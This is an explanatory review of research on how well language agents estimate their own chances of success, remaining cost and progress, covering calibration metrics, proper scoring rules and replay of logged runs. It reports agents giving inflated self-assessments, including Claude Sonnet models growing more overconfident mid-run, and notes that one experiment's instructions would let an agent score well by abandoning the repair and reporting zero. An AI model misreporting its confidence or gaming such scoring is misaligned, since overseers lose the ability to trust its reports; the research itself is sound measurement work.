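# Evaluating language agents' self-knowledge and calibration from logged trajectories

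## Agents, trajectories and the measurement of stated confidence

A language agent is a language model that works in a loop until its task ends. At each step, it acts through a tool, such as a code editor or a search engine, reads the result, and picks the next action. The agent can also answer questions about how likely it is to succeed, how far along it is, and what resources the rest of the task will take. Researchers test these answers by comparing them with what happened. Complete records of past runs make this practical because a researcher can return a model to any point in a recorded run and ask the questions there.

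### One run in six steps

Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February and a coding agent gets the bug report. Its run might look like this, with usage counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Step | Action | Result | Tokens | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the project's files | Finds a module for dates | 2,000 | 13,000 |
| 2 | Search for the date function | Finds it | 1,000 | 12,000 |
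| 3 | Write a test for 29 February | The test crashes, as reported | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | Edit the function | File saved | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | Run all tests | New test passes, an older one fails | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | Revise the edit and submit | Run ends | 3,000 | 0 |

Tests that the agent never saw then decide whether the repair counts as a success.

The trajectory is the full record of the run: the task, the agent's reasoning if logged, the actions, the results (or observations), the costs and the outcome. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines a trajectory as a sequence of thoughts, actions and results, and studies 120 trajectories from three coding agents. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives a more formal definition, in which an agent is a policy $\pi$, a rule that maps the history $h_t$ of everything up to step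 $t$ to the next action, $a_t=\pi(h_t)$. A prefix is the part of a trajectory up to a chosen step, such as steps 1 to 3 in the table.

At any prefix, a researcher can ask about success, remaining cost or progress. The log records success as a yes-or-no outcome. It also gives the remaining cost, which *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as $R_k=C_T-C_k$, the total cost of the run minus the cost up to step $k$. After step 3, that is 15,000 minus 6,000, or 9,000 tokens.

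Progress is harder to measure. After step 3, the agent has taken half its steps and spent 40% of its tokens but has not yet changed a line of the program. Assigning a true value to progress requires a standard for how much work the task needs. *DetourBench* (2026) restricts its environments so that the minimum number of actions needed can be computed. It reports the remaining work separately from success, because an agent that stopped one action short and an agent that never found the evidence it needed would both be scored only as failures.

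### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied two probabilities in models of up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has already proposed being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that it will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. They sampled thirty answers to each question, used the share that was correct as the true value of P(IK), and trained models to predict it. A model trained on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion.

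They also raised a doubt that remains a concern in the field, that a model might learn how hard a question is in general and nothing about itself. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data and found that each model predicted its own knowledge somewhat better than the other's.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, carried the idea over to agents as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed":

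$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

Here $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ the task, and $\mathcal{I}$ the information available when the model is asked, which may be the task description alone, a partial trajectory or a finished repair. They asked before, during and after coding runs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, from the same winter, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for an estimate after every tool call of a coding task. Both groups found the estimates too high on average.

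One difference between P(IK) and P(IS) is that, with P(IS), evidence arrives while the agent is working. Before step 1 the coding agent has only a bug report, at step 3 it has confirmed the crash, and at step 5 it learns that its first repair broke something else. A sensible estimate should change at each of these points. Lin and colleagues compare this to a project manager re-estimating the remaining timeline at every milestone.

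The outcome also depends on what the agent does next. Continuing from the same prefix after step 5, an agent that revises its edit will probably succeed, while one that submits at once will probably fail. The chance of success therefore depends on both the prefix and the agent that continues from it, and an estimate is partly a prediction of the agent's own future behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list further complications: an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil everything after it while the agent's confidence stays high; tools fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows; and a breakdown mid-run may not be visible in the last step.

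Sampling thirty answers to a trivia question is quick, but one run in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues could take about fifteen minutes. A log usually holds only one run per task, so it records a single success or failure, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had the fraction of sampled answers that were correct.

### Calibration and discrimination in ten runs

The estimator is the model that states the confidence, whether or not it also produced the run. Its estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the runs it rates at 0.7 succeed. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes perfect calibration as $\Pr(Z=1\mid C)=C$, where $C$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to runs that succeed than to runs that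 fail.

An estimator can have either without the other. The following example uses three estimators and ten invented runs. Four of the runs succeed, so the base rate, the share of runs that succeed, is 0.4.

| Runs | Outcome | Flat | Inflated | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | success | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | success | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5, 6 | failure | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | failure | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

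The flat estimator gives every run the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between runs. The inflated estimator separates successes from failures perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because it gives 0.7 to six runs that all fail. The graded estimator is calibrated, since three of its five runs at 0.6 succeed and one of its five at 0.2 does, but it discriminates imperfectly.

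Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the first property. It sorts the runs into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of runs in bin $b$, $N$ the number of all runs, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of the bin that succeeded and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ its mean estimate. With bins a tenth wide, the flat estimator fills one bin, with a gap of zero, and its ECE is 0. On fresh runs the success rate would drift a little from 0.4 and the ECE would be near zero instead of exactly zero. The inflated estimator gets $0.4\times0.1+0.6\times0.7=0.46$. The graded one gets 0.

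The choice of bins can change ECE substantially. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each. With ten runs, Kadavath's method would put one run in each bin, and the flat estimator's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.48.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, so lower is better:

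$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For the flat estimator this is $(4\times0.6^2+6\times0.4^2)/10=0.24$. The inflated estimator scores $(4\times0.1^2+6\times0.7^2)/10=0.298$, worse than stating the base rate, even though its ranking is perfect. The graded estimator scores 0.20.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score to evaluate rain forecasts. He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his values run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones. He also showed that a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by stating the long-run frequency every time. For a base rate $r$, this gives a modern score of $r(1-r)$, which is 0.24 when four runs in ten succeed and 0.09 when one in ten does. A low Brier score on a hard task may therefore mean very little. Kadavath and colleagues saw this with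 code problems, which their small models failed so often that a low Brier score was nearly automatic.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the probability that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

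with $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures. The ten runs make $4\times6=24$ pairs. Every pair is a tie for the flat estimator, which gives 0.5, the value of pure chance. The inflated estimator orders all 24 correctly and gets 1. The graded estimator orders 12 correctly, ties 10 and reverses 2, so its AUROC is $17/24$, or about 0.71.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
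| Inflated | 0.46 | 0.298 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it for that reason, since the confidence that models state in words is often badly scaled. Bad scaling is also easier to fix than bad ordering. With enough labelled runs, an evaluator can learn that this estimator's 0.9 means 1 and its 0.7 means 0, and relabel them, but no relabelling helps the flat estimator. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, passing a model's estimates through a single fitted curve cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC of those estimates was 0.58, so they ended up well calibrated but still close to useless for telling good repairs from bad ones.

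A model with middling discrimination must withhold many correct answers to cut its error rate substantially. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROC values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. These figures are for single answers, and agents on long tasks may not do as well.

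### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would game the scoring system instead of stating what they thought. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to do so. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule proper if reporting what she believes gives a forecaster the best score she can expect, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

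The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. If the chance of success, on the best information available, is $q$ and the estimator states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The estimator cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. With $q=0.4$, an honest report of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for a report of 0.7 and 0.60 for a report of 1.

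Other reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. Replacing the squared difference with the absolute difference $|p-y|$ makes the expected score at $q=0.4$ equal to $0.4+0.2p$, which is lowest at $p=0$. An estimator trained on that score would learn to give every such run a zero chance of success. The flat and graded estimators both have an ECE of 0, so ECE does not penalize an estimator that has the graded one's information but states only the base rate. AUROC gives no reason to state 0.6 instead of 0.95 if the order stays the same. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports all three measures together.

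### Starting, continuing, stopping and asking for help

Kaddour and colleagues connect the time at which an agent is asked for an estimate with the decision it can inform. An estimate before a run informs whether to commit resources, one during the run informs whether to stop early or call in a human, and one afterwards informs which results a person should review. Lin and colleagues add that an agent that cannot tell what it needs cannot decide when to ask for more resources or how to divide a budget among parts of a task.

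How high a probability must be depends on the stakes. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive the threshold for trusting a model's output, and the same reasoning covers the choice to attempt a task. Let $U_s$ be what one gains by going ahead, as against holding back, when the attempt would succeed, and $U_f$ what one gains by holding back when it would fail. Going ahead pays if

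$$p>\frac{U_f}{U_s+U_f}$$

Barkan and colleagues tested a case of this kind by offering models coding contracts that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure, so the threshold for accepting one was 0.5. On the ten invented runs, the flat estimator would decline everything and earn nothing. The graded estimator would accept five contracts, succeed in three and come out one dollar ahead. The inflated estimator would accept all ten and lose two dollars, even though it ranks the runs best. The models in the actual experiment had a similar problem. Their choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

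The decision to continue a run should take into account the tokens still needed and ignore those already used. Suppose the calendar repair is worth 30,000 tokens and an abandoned run is worth nothing. The full run takes 15,000 tokens, so starting makes sense only if the chance of success is above 0.5. After step 5, the run needs only 3,000 more tokens, so continuing makes sense at any chance above 0.1. An agent that estimates its chance at 0.3 should therefore not start the run, but should finish it if it has the same estimate after step 5. If a programmer's advice at that point would raise the chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the advice is worth up to 15,000 tokens. An agent that already puts its chance at 0.95 has little reason to ask.

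## Recording a run and replaying it up to a chosen point

In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues first let the agent finish its task uninterrupted while the software logs everything. They then go back through the log and ask their question at one turn after another. A turn is one round in which the agent acts and reads the result.

### The procedure step by step

For a run of $T$ turns, the procedure is:

1. Run the agent until the task ends. At each turn $t$, store the observation, the reasoning, the action and the cost $c_t$. At the end, store the outcome.
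2. Take a turn $k$ between 1 and $T-1$ and open a fresh conversation with turns 1 to $k$ as its history.
3. Append a summary of the usage so far, together with the budget.
4. Ask the estimator whether the agent can still finish within the budget. It must answer with an interval for the remaining cost, $[\hat R_k^{\mathrm{lo}}, \hat R_k^{\mathrm{hi}}]$, or with the word "impossible".
5. Score the answer against the outcome and the realised remaining cost $R_k$.
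6. Return to step 2 with the next turn.

The estimator answers a query after every turn except the last, when nothing remains to estimate, so a run of $T$ turns gives $T-1$ answers. Its input excludes later turns, later tool results, the outcome and the actual remaining cost. It also excludes the estimator's earlier answers, because each query starts from the log.

In the main experiments, the estimator is the same model that produced the run, but the procedure doesn't require this. One example command published with Lin and colleagues' code has Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, make estimates from runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

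### A three-turn run, query by query

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a search agent that has 1,400 tokens to find out which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. It searches for the author (420 tokens), searches for J. R. R. Tolkien's education (390) and answers "Exeter College, Oxford" (180). The run uses 990 tokens in total and yields two queries.

| Query | History shown | Usage shown | Example answer | True remaining cost |
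|---|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | The question, the first search, the result naming Tolkien | 420 of 1,400 | 450 to 700 | 570 |
| After turn 2 | The same, plus the second search and the result naming Exeter College | 810 of 1,400 | 120 to 250 | 180 |

The prompt appears below the history. In the search experiments, it lists the number of completed turns, the input and output tokens for each turn, and the total limit. The estimator must then judge whether the agent can finish and, if so, give an interval that is as tight as possible while still covering the true value. The yes-or-no judgement takes priority over a tight interval. In a second version of the example, the agent looks for Tolkien's letters instead, finds nothing relevant and uses up all 1,400 tokens, so the right answer is "impossible".

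A pilot study also asked for an estimate before the first turn, when the estimator has only the task to go on.

Lin and colleagues decided against asking the agent for estimates while it works because the tokens used for estimating would be mixed with those used for the task. Suppose each estimate took 100 tokens. With live questions after turns 1 and 2, the Tolkien run would use 1,190 tokens instead of 990, and the number still to be used after the first answer would be 670 instead of 570. A live answer also stays in the agent's context, where it may influence what the agent does next.

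These token counts include only new tokens. The model behind an agent processes the whole history again at every turn, and counting that would bring the Tolkien run to 420 + 810 + 990 = 2,220 tokens. The log also has to include tokens that never appear in the saved text. For their training data, Lin and colleagues took output token counts from the model provider's records because the saved messages can leave out hidden reasoning.

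### How much the estimator sees

A prompt that leaves out the rest of the run can still bias the estimate. The Sokoban and search prompts include an example of a three-turn interaction, and the coding prompt advises the estimator to consider what a run typically needs, such as "one or two repair iterations". A model could take either as a hint about how long runs usually last. Qwen3-235B's coding runs averaged 63 turns, so the mention of one or two repairs may well have lowered the estimates for that model.

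Other researchers give the estimator only part of the run, or information the agent itself didn't have. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to stop coding runs that are likely to fail. The model's input is the step count and the three most recent pairs of action and result, within a limit of 1,600 tokens. Each check therefore takes little compute, but the model can't detect a mistake made twenty steps earlier unless its effects are still visible in that input.

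*EarlyEval* (2026) predicts benchmark results from unfinished runs. Its inputs include 54 features that compare the files, functions and tests the agent has touched with those in the reference solution. These features are reasonable for making benchmarking cheaper, since the benchmark's owner has the solution, but they would invalidate a test of self-knowledge because the agent has no access to it.

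### Choosing where to ask

Asking at every turn uses the whole log, but it takes a lot of compute and lets long runs dominate the sample. If all turns are equally long, the $T-1$ queries make the estimator read the equivalent of $(T-1)/2$ complete runs, or 31 for a run of 63 turns. Short runs contribute very few prefixes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.78 turns on the search questions, so its 128 runs gave only about 100 prefixes, and the questions it answered in a single turn gave none.

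The imbalance is worst on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults reported on GitHub, where each model had 712 to 3,715 candidate prefixes. Lin and colleagues therefore used at most 512 per model. They sorted a model's runs by number of turns, divided them into eight groups of nearly equal size, and drew prefixes at random while rotating through the groups and the runs within them. With 64 runs, an even rotation takes about eight prefixes from each. A 100-turn run then counts about as much as a 10-turn run, whereas asking at every turn would have produced 99 prefixes from the longer run and 9 from the shorter. They wanted to prevent unusually long runs from filling the sample with highly correlated prefixes, and to keep the sample size comparable to those in the other environments.

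A simpler sampling method draws one point per run. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains a model to predict outcomes from partial runs, cuts each training query at a length drawn uniformly from 1 to the full number of steps. Every run then has equal weight, and every stage of a run has the same chance of selection.

Kaddour and colleagues asked for mid-run estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's total steps. Nobody can locate these points until the run has ended. The calendar repair from the previous section took six steps, so its halfway point came after step 3, but neither the agent nor an observer could have known that at the time. These points are easy to find in a log and convenient for comparing runs of different lengths, but a monitor watching a live run could not use them.

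The prompt can make this worse. The excerpt that Kaddour and colleagues print asks the estimator to "Evaluate agent progress at 25/50/75% of execution". If an estimator also learns which of the three points it is at, it can work out the length of the whole run. For example, thirty steps at the 25% mark means 120 steps in all. The estimator can then predict much of the remaining token use without understanding the task. In the calendar run, 6,000 tokens at the halfway mark suggests another 6,000 to come, which is a fair first guess at the true 9,000. Knowing the length can also help the estimator predict success, since length and outcome are often related. Liang and colleagues observe that in their data the stretches of log from failing runs often come later and at higher spending. To avoid the leak, the prompt can give the steps taken so far and leave out the fraction.

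Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, avoid this problem differently. Their agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web, state a confidence at every step of the live run. The researchers wait until the run ends to select the confidences at eleven equally spaced points, from 0% to 100% of the run, so none can reflect knowledge of the run's length. The analysis excludes runs of fewer than eleven steps. This probably removes many runs on one of the three benchmarks, a set of expert-level exam questions, where runs averaged 13.5 steps.

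Fixed checkpoints can be chosen without knowing how a run will continue. Liang and colleagues check at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, so a run that ends before step 5 is never checked. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets seven landmarks between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens in a study of 147,002 coding runs. At each landmark, it includes only runs that are still going, as a live monitor would have to. The set of runs therefore changes between landmarks, and a score at 60,000 tokens describes only the longer runs, so the paper reports the share of runs that remain at each landmark. It treats 20,000 tokens as the main decision point because nearly all runs are still active there and the agents have done real work. In the study's primary collection, 88% of the runs active at that point had executed a test and 33% had edited code.

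Stopping the replay at a fixed step or token count is better for studying whether an agent could have stopped itself in time, because a live system could apply the same rule. Stopping at a fraction of the run is suited to describing how estimates develop, as long as the estimator has no access to the fraction.

### Replaying text and rebuilding the environment

BAGEN replays only text. The estimator reads what the agent did and what the environment returned, but it cannot act in the puzzle, repository or warehouse itself. Text is enough for any question that a model can answer by reading, including the run's chance of success, remaining cost and progress. Replaying text also takes little compute and works on logs that other people have published. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, took their runs from two public collections.

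Some questions can only be answered with a working environment. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimators could read files, search the code and inspect its version history, but could not run tests. Giving an estimator this access partway through a run requires the repository as it stood at that step, because a copy from the end of the run would include edits the agent had not yet made. A working environment is also needed to let an agent continue from a prefix, for instance to find out how often it would succeed from there, or to try a different action at step $k$.

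One way to rebuild an environment is to start it afresh and repeat the recorded actions. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) does this to obtain starting points for training. It selects up to three cut points from each run, each directly after an agent turn. It then replays the actions before each point and accepts the point only if the replay passes a check.

The check matters because the same actions do not always lead to the same state. In Sokoban, a given series of moves always leaves the boxes in the same places. BAGEN's Warehouse simulation adds random noise to customer demand, so the same orders can result in different sales unless the random numbers are also repeated. A live search engine may return different pages a week later, and logging cannot prevent that.

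Researchers can also store the rebuilt states, which saves repeating the actions for every new attempt. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) keeps images, which are complete copies of the software environment, for prefixes of coding runs. In a check on ten prefixes, the stored images led to the same code changes, byte for byte, and cut reconstruction time by 96%. The images took up about 64 GB for 120 prefixes. At that rate, the 512 prefixes that BAGEN uses per model on SWE-bench would need roughly 270 GB, whereas the text of the same prefixes fits easily on a laptop.

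### The four environments in BAGEN

Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant, and Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off and the others with reasoning set low, both when acting and when estimating. The models therefore made their estimates with little or no reasoning, and they might do better with more.

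| Environment | Task | Runs per model | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets on an 8×8 grid | 128 | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer a question by combining facts from several searches | 128 | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair a reported software fault | 64 | 160 turns, plus a token budget for each model |
| Warehouse | Manage a consumer-electronics supplier | 128 | Weeks, storage and spending |

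Sokoban tests planning when mistakes can be permanent, because the player can push a box but not pull it. In Search-R1, each turn is either one search or the final answer. SWE-bench has the longest runs, where the agent uses tokens to read code, edit it, run tests and repair failed attempts.

Warehouse concerns money and goods instead of the model's own computation. The agent starts with $500,000 and no stock, orders products from factories, ships them and supplies five retailers. Demand comes from 22 weeks of real sales by an American distributor. Lin and colleagues had to adjust the simulation so that the agent's decisions would matter within a run. Early versions began with full shelves, so decisions had little effect for about the first three of the eleven turns. With realistic production and shipping times, an order placed on the first day would not have arrived until the last turn,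 so they shortened both.

These runs last 24 weeks and 12 turns according to the main text, but 22 weeks and 11 turns according to the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because 128 runs of 11 turns give 1,280 prefixes, exactly the number it lists for four of the five models. The main text also gives 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for each pair of model and task, which cannot be correct for SWE-bench, where the maximum is 512, or for Warehouse. That range is closer to each model's total across all four environments.

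A Warehouse run ends with more cash or less, and no amount counts as success in itself. To get a yes-or-no question, Lin and colleagues attach a cash target and three budgets to each finished run. The answer is "feasible" if the logged run meets all four conditions. They assign half of the runs at random to each answer and construct the conditions to match:

- For feasible cases, the cash target is 50% to 100% of what the run earned. The time budget equals the run's actual length, and the storage and spending budgets are 1.0 to 1.2 times what it used.
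- For infeasible cases, they draw each of the four as a multiple between 0.5 and 2.0 of the run's actual figure, and draw again until the run fails at least one condition.

The even split keeps an estimator that always answers "feasible" from scoring well. Lin and colleagues say they are not suggesting that real supply decisions fail half the time, so the probabilities given by an estimator tuned to these cases would not apply to a real company.

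Because all models' runs lasted the full number of turns, this construction always sets the time budget in a feasible case to the full length of the simulation. In an infeasible case, the budget almost never equals the full length. A model can't discover this pattern from a single case, but one trained on many cases could learn to look only at the time budget, and Lin and colleagues did train a model on Warehouse cases. A safer design would vary the time budget in feasible cases too.

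### What the budget does to the labels

In the three environments with token budgets, "impossible" is the correct answer if the logged run failed or used more tokens than the budget allowed. Both conditions depend only on how the run ended, so the label is the same at every turn. Suppose a Sokoban agent pushes a box into a corner at turn 6 and can never get it out. The prefixes from turns 1 to 5 are also labeled "impossible", although the puzzle was still solvable then. When the agent is asked at one of those turns whether it can still finish, its answer is therefore graded against what it went on to do in the logged run.

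In *BAGEN*, Lin and colleagues give each model its own token budget on SWE-bench, equal to the median for that model's runs. If that median covers all of the model's runs, about half of them exceed it. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired the fault in 71.9% of its runs, so at least a fifth of its runs would be successful repairs labelled "impossible" for exceeding the budget. Liang and colleagues object to stopping rules built on such budgets because the rules can cut off a run that would eventually pass. In *StopLoss* they label each part of a run by the run's final test result alone, so a success that uses many tokens still counts as a success. Both kinds of label are legitimate, but they measure different things, and an estimator that correctly predicts a success that goes over budget would be wrong under *BAGEN*'s labels and right under those of *StopLoss*.

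BAGEN is also unclear about whether the budget applied during the run. Lin and colleagues describe a procedure in which the agent runs "without any budget constraint", but a few paragraphs earlier they state that a run ends and counts as a failure if it exceeds its cap. In the appendix, the Sokoban agent works under a budget of 2,500 tokens and the search agent under one of 3,500.

If a Sokoban run that would solve its puzzle after 3,100 tokens is recorded without a cap, the log shows a success and the total number of tokens used. A researcher can label the run "impossible" for a budget of 2,500 tokens and "feasible" for one of 3,500, and can calculate that 1,100 tokens remained after the first 2,000. With a cap of 2,500, the log ends there and shows a failure. The label for a budget of 2,500 is the same, but the researcher cannot tell whether the agent was stuck or slow, or relabel the run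 for a larger budget. Only 500 tokens appear to remain after the first 2,000, because the log ends at the cap. This error does not affect BAGEN's interval scores, since Lin and colleagues score intervals only on successful runs. An agent that knew about the cap might also have hurried or taken shortcuts, which would make even the successful runs differ from unconstrained ones.

Two details suggest that the runs were recorded without a cap. The code published by Lin and colleagues sets the token limits for Sokoban and Search-R1 in the estimation stage, after the runs have been recorded. In their training data from Sokoban, they also labelled a prefix "possible" only if the run had succeeded and its total token use was within the budget. The second condition would have been unnecessary if every run had already stopped at the limit.

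## Estimates of success before, during and after a run

Two studies give the most detailed account of how models rate their chances of success at different stages of a run. Barkan and colleagues questioned coding agents live, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate assessor built on the same model as the agent. Both groups found every model overconfident, but confidence rose during a run in the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan's group tested and fell in all three models that Kaddour's group tested.

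### Predicting success on a single-step task

The simplest case involves no run. In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues had models read each of the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark and state how likely they were to solve it in one attempt. Separately, the models wrote the code. The prompt warned that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake", but it did not tell the models to avoid overconfidence. For models that can reason before they answer, the researchers set the reasoning budget to zero, because these models could otherwise have worked out the whole solution in hidden reasoning before giving an estimate.

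Every Llama, GPT and Claude model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most models' predictions still separated the problems they would solve from those they would not better than chance. Models with greater general ability were not reliably less overconfident or better at separating the two, except among the Claude models, where overconfidence fell steadily with ability and AUROC tended to rise. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

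One attempt per problem is a noisy measure of what a model can do. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small models with frontier models on command-line tasks, instead uses each model's success rate over repeated attempts at the same task. Each model also estimates its chance of success five times per task from the instruction alone, and the mean of these estimates is its confidence. The paper calculates overconfidence by comparing this mean with the success rate, so a task that a model solves half the time counts as 0.5.

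### Questioning an agent after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues ran agents on 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, it received a message with the number of calls it had used and a request to estimate how likely it was to fix the fault with the calls it had left. After submitting its repair, it gave a final estimate of whether the repair worked.

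The instructions told the agent that 70 calls were more than the task needed, that the task might be easy or impossible, and that it would be evaluated on the accuracy of its estimates but should still try its best at the task. Taken literally, these instructions would let an agent score well by abandoning the repair and reporting a zero chance of success. The results do not suggest that agents did this, since their estimates stayed too high.

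The researchers tested ten configurations. The five from OpenAI were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, GPT-5.1 with reasoning off, and GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. The five from Anthropic included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, each with a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens.

Runs end at different times, which complicates any score for "step 40". If the agent submits task $i$ at call $n_i$, Barkan and colleagues carry its estimate at that call forward to every later step:

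$$\hat p_{i,s}=\hat p_{i,n_i}\qquad\text{for } s>n_i$$

If an agent submits at call 25 with an estimate of 0.9, that estimate is carried forward to steps 26 to 70, so the AUROC at each step covers the same set of tasks. Dropping finished runs would leave a shrinking group of long runs, which are probably on harder tasks. However, the late steps give little information about agents that are still working. The budget rarely limited the agents, so most of the estimates at step 60 must come from runs that had already ended.

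### Rising confidence in the Claude Sonnet models

For most models, estimates did not improve as the agents got to know their tasks, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues had expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident.

In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. The models' confidence grew quickly on tasks they later solved and slowly on tasks they later failed, so the confidence gap between the two groups widened and then narrowed. Four invented runs illustrate this.

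| Run | Outcome | Step 1 | Step 15 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| B | success | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | failure | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| D | failure | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Mean estimate | | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Half of these runs succeed, so the mean estimate gets further from the actual success rate of 50% at every stage. At step 15, the successful runs all have higher estimates than the failed ones, and a monitor using those estimates would catch both failures. By step 60, the estimates would make the failures hard to distinguish from the successes.

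In the OpenAI models, by contrast, AUROC rose over the course of the run in all except GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than at step 1 in four of the ten configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Several Sonnet models also recovered much of their discrimination when they had to look back at their answer after submitting it. The information was apparently still available to them, but their running estimates had stopped reflecting it.

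Reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse on both overconfidence and AUROC, although Barkan and colleagues had thought that training to reason would encourage models to correct course and calibrate their confidence. GPT-5.1 offers the cleanest comparison because it was tested with reasoning on and off, and its discrimination improved during the run only with reasoning off. However, the reasoning budgets were modest, and models with larger ones might do better.

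### A separate assessor at five points

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose repairs change 107 lines across four files on average. The agents solved 35% of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 27% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each agent, an assessor based on the same model estimated the chance of success. Using the same model for both roles meant that differences between the estimates would reflect the assessor's information rather than its ability.

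The assessor gave estimates before the run, at the three mid-run checkpoints, and after the run. It based the first on the task description and the repository. For the last, it received the agent's finished patch (the proposed change to the code) and could explore the repository with the patch applied.

| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
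| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

The mean estimates are far too high both before the run and at the end. Gemini's estimates before the run average 99%, so they can differ little between easy and hard tasks. Most of the errors are overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3.

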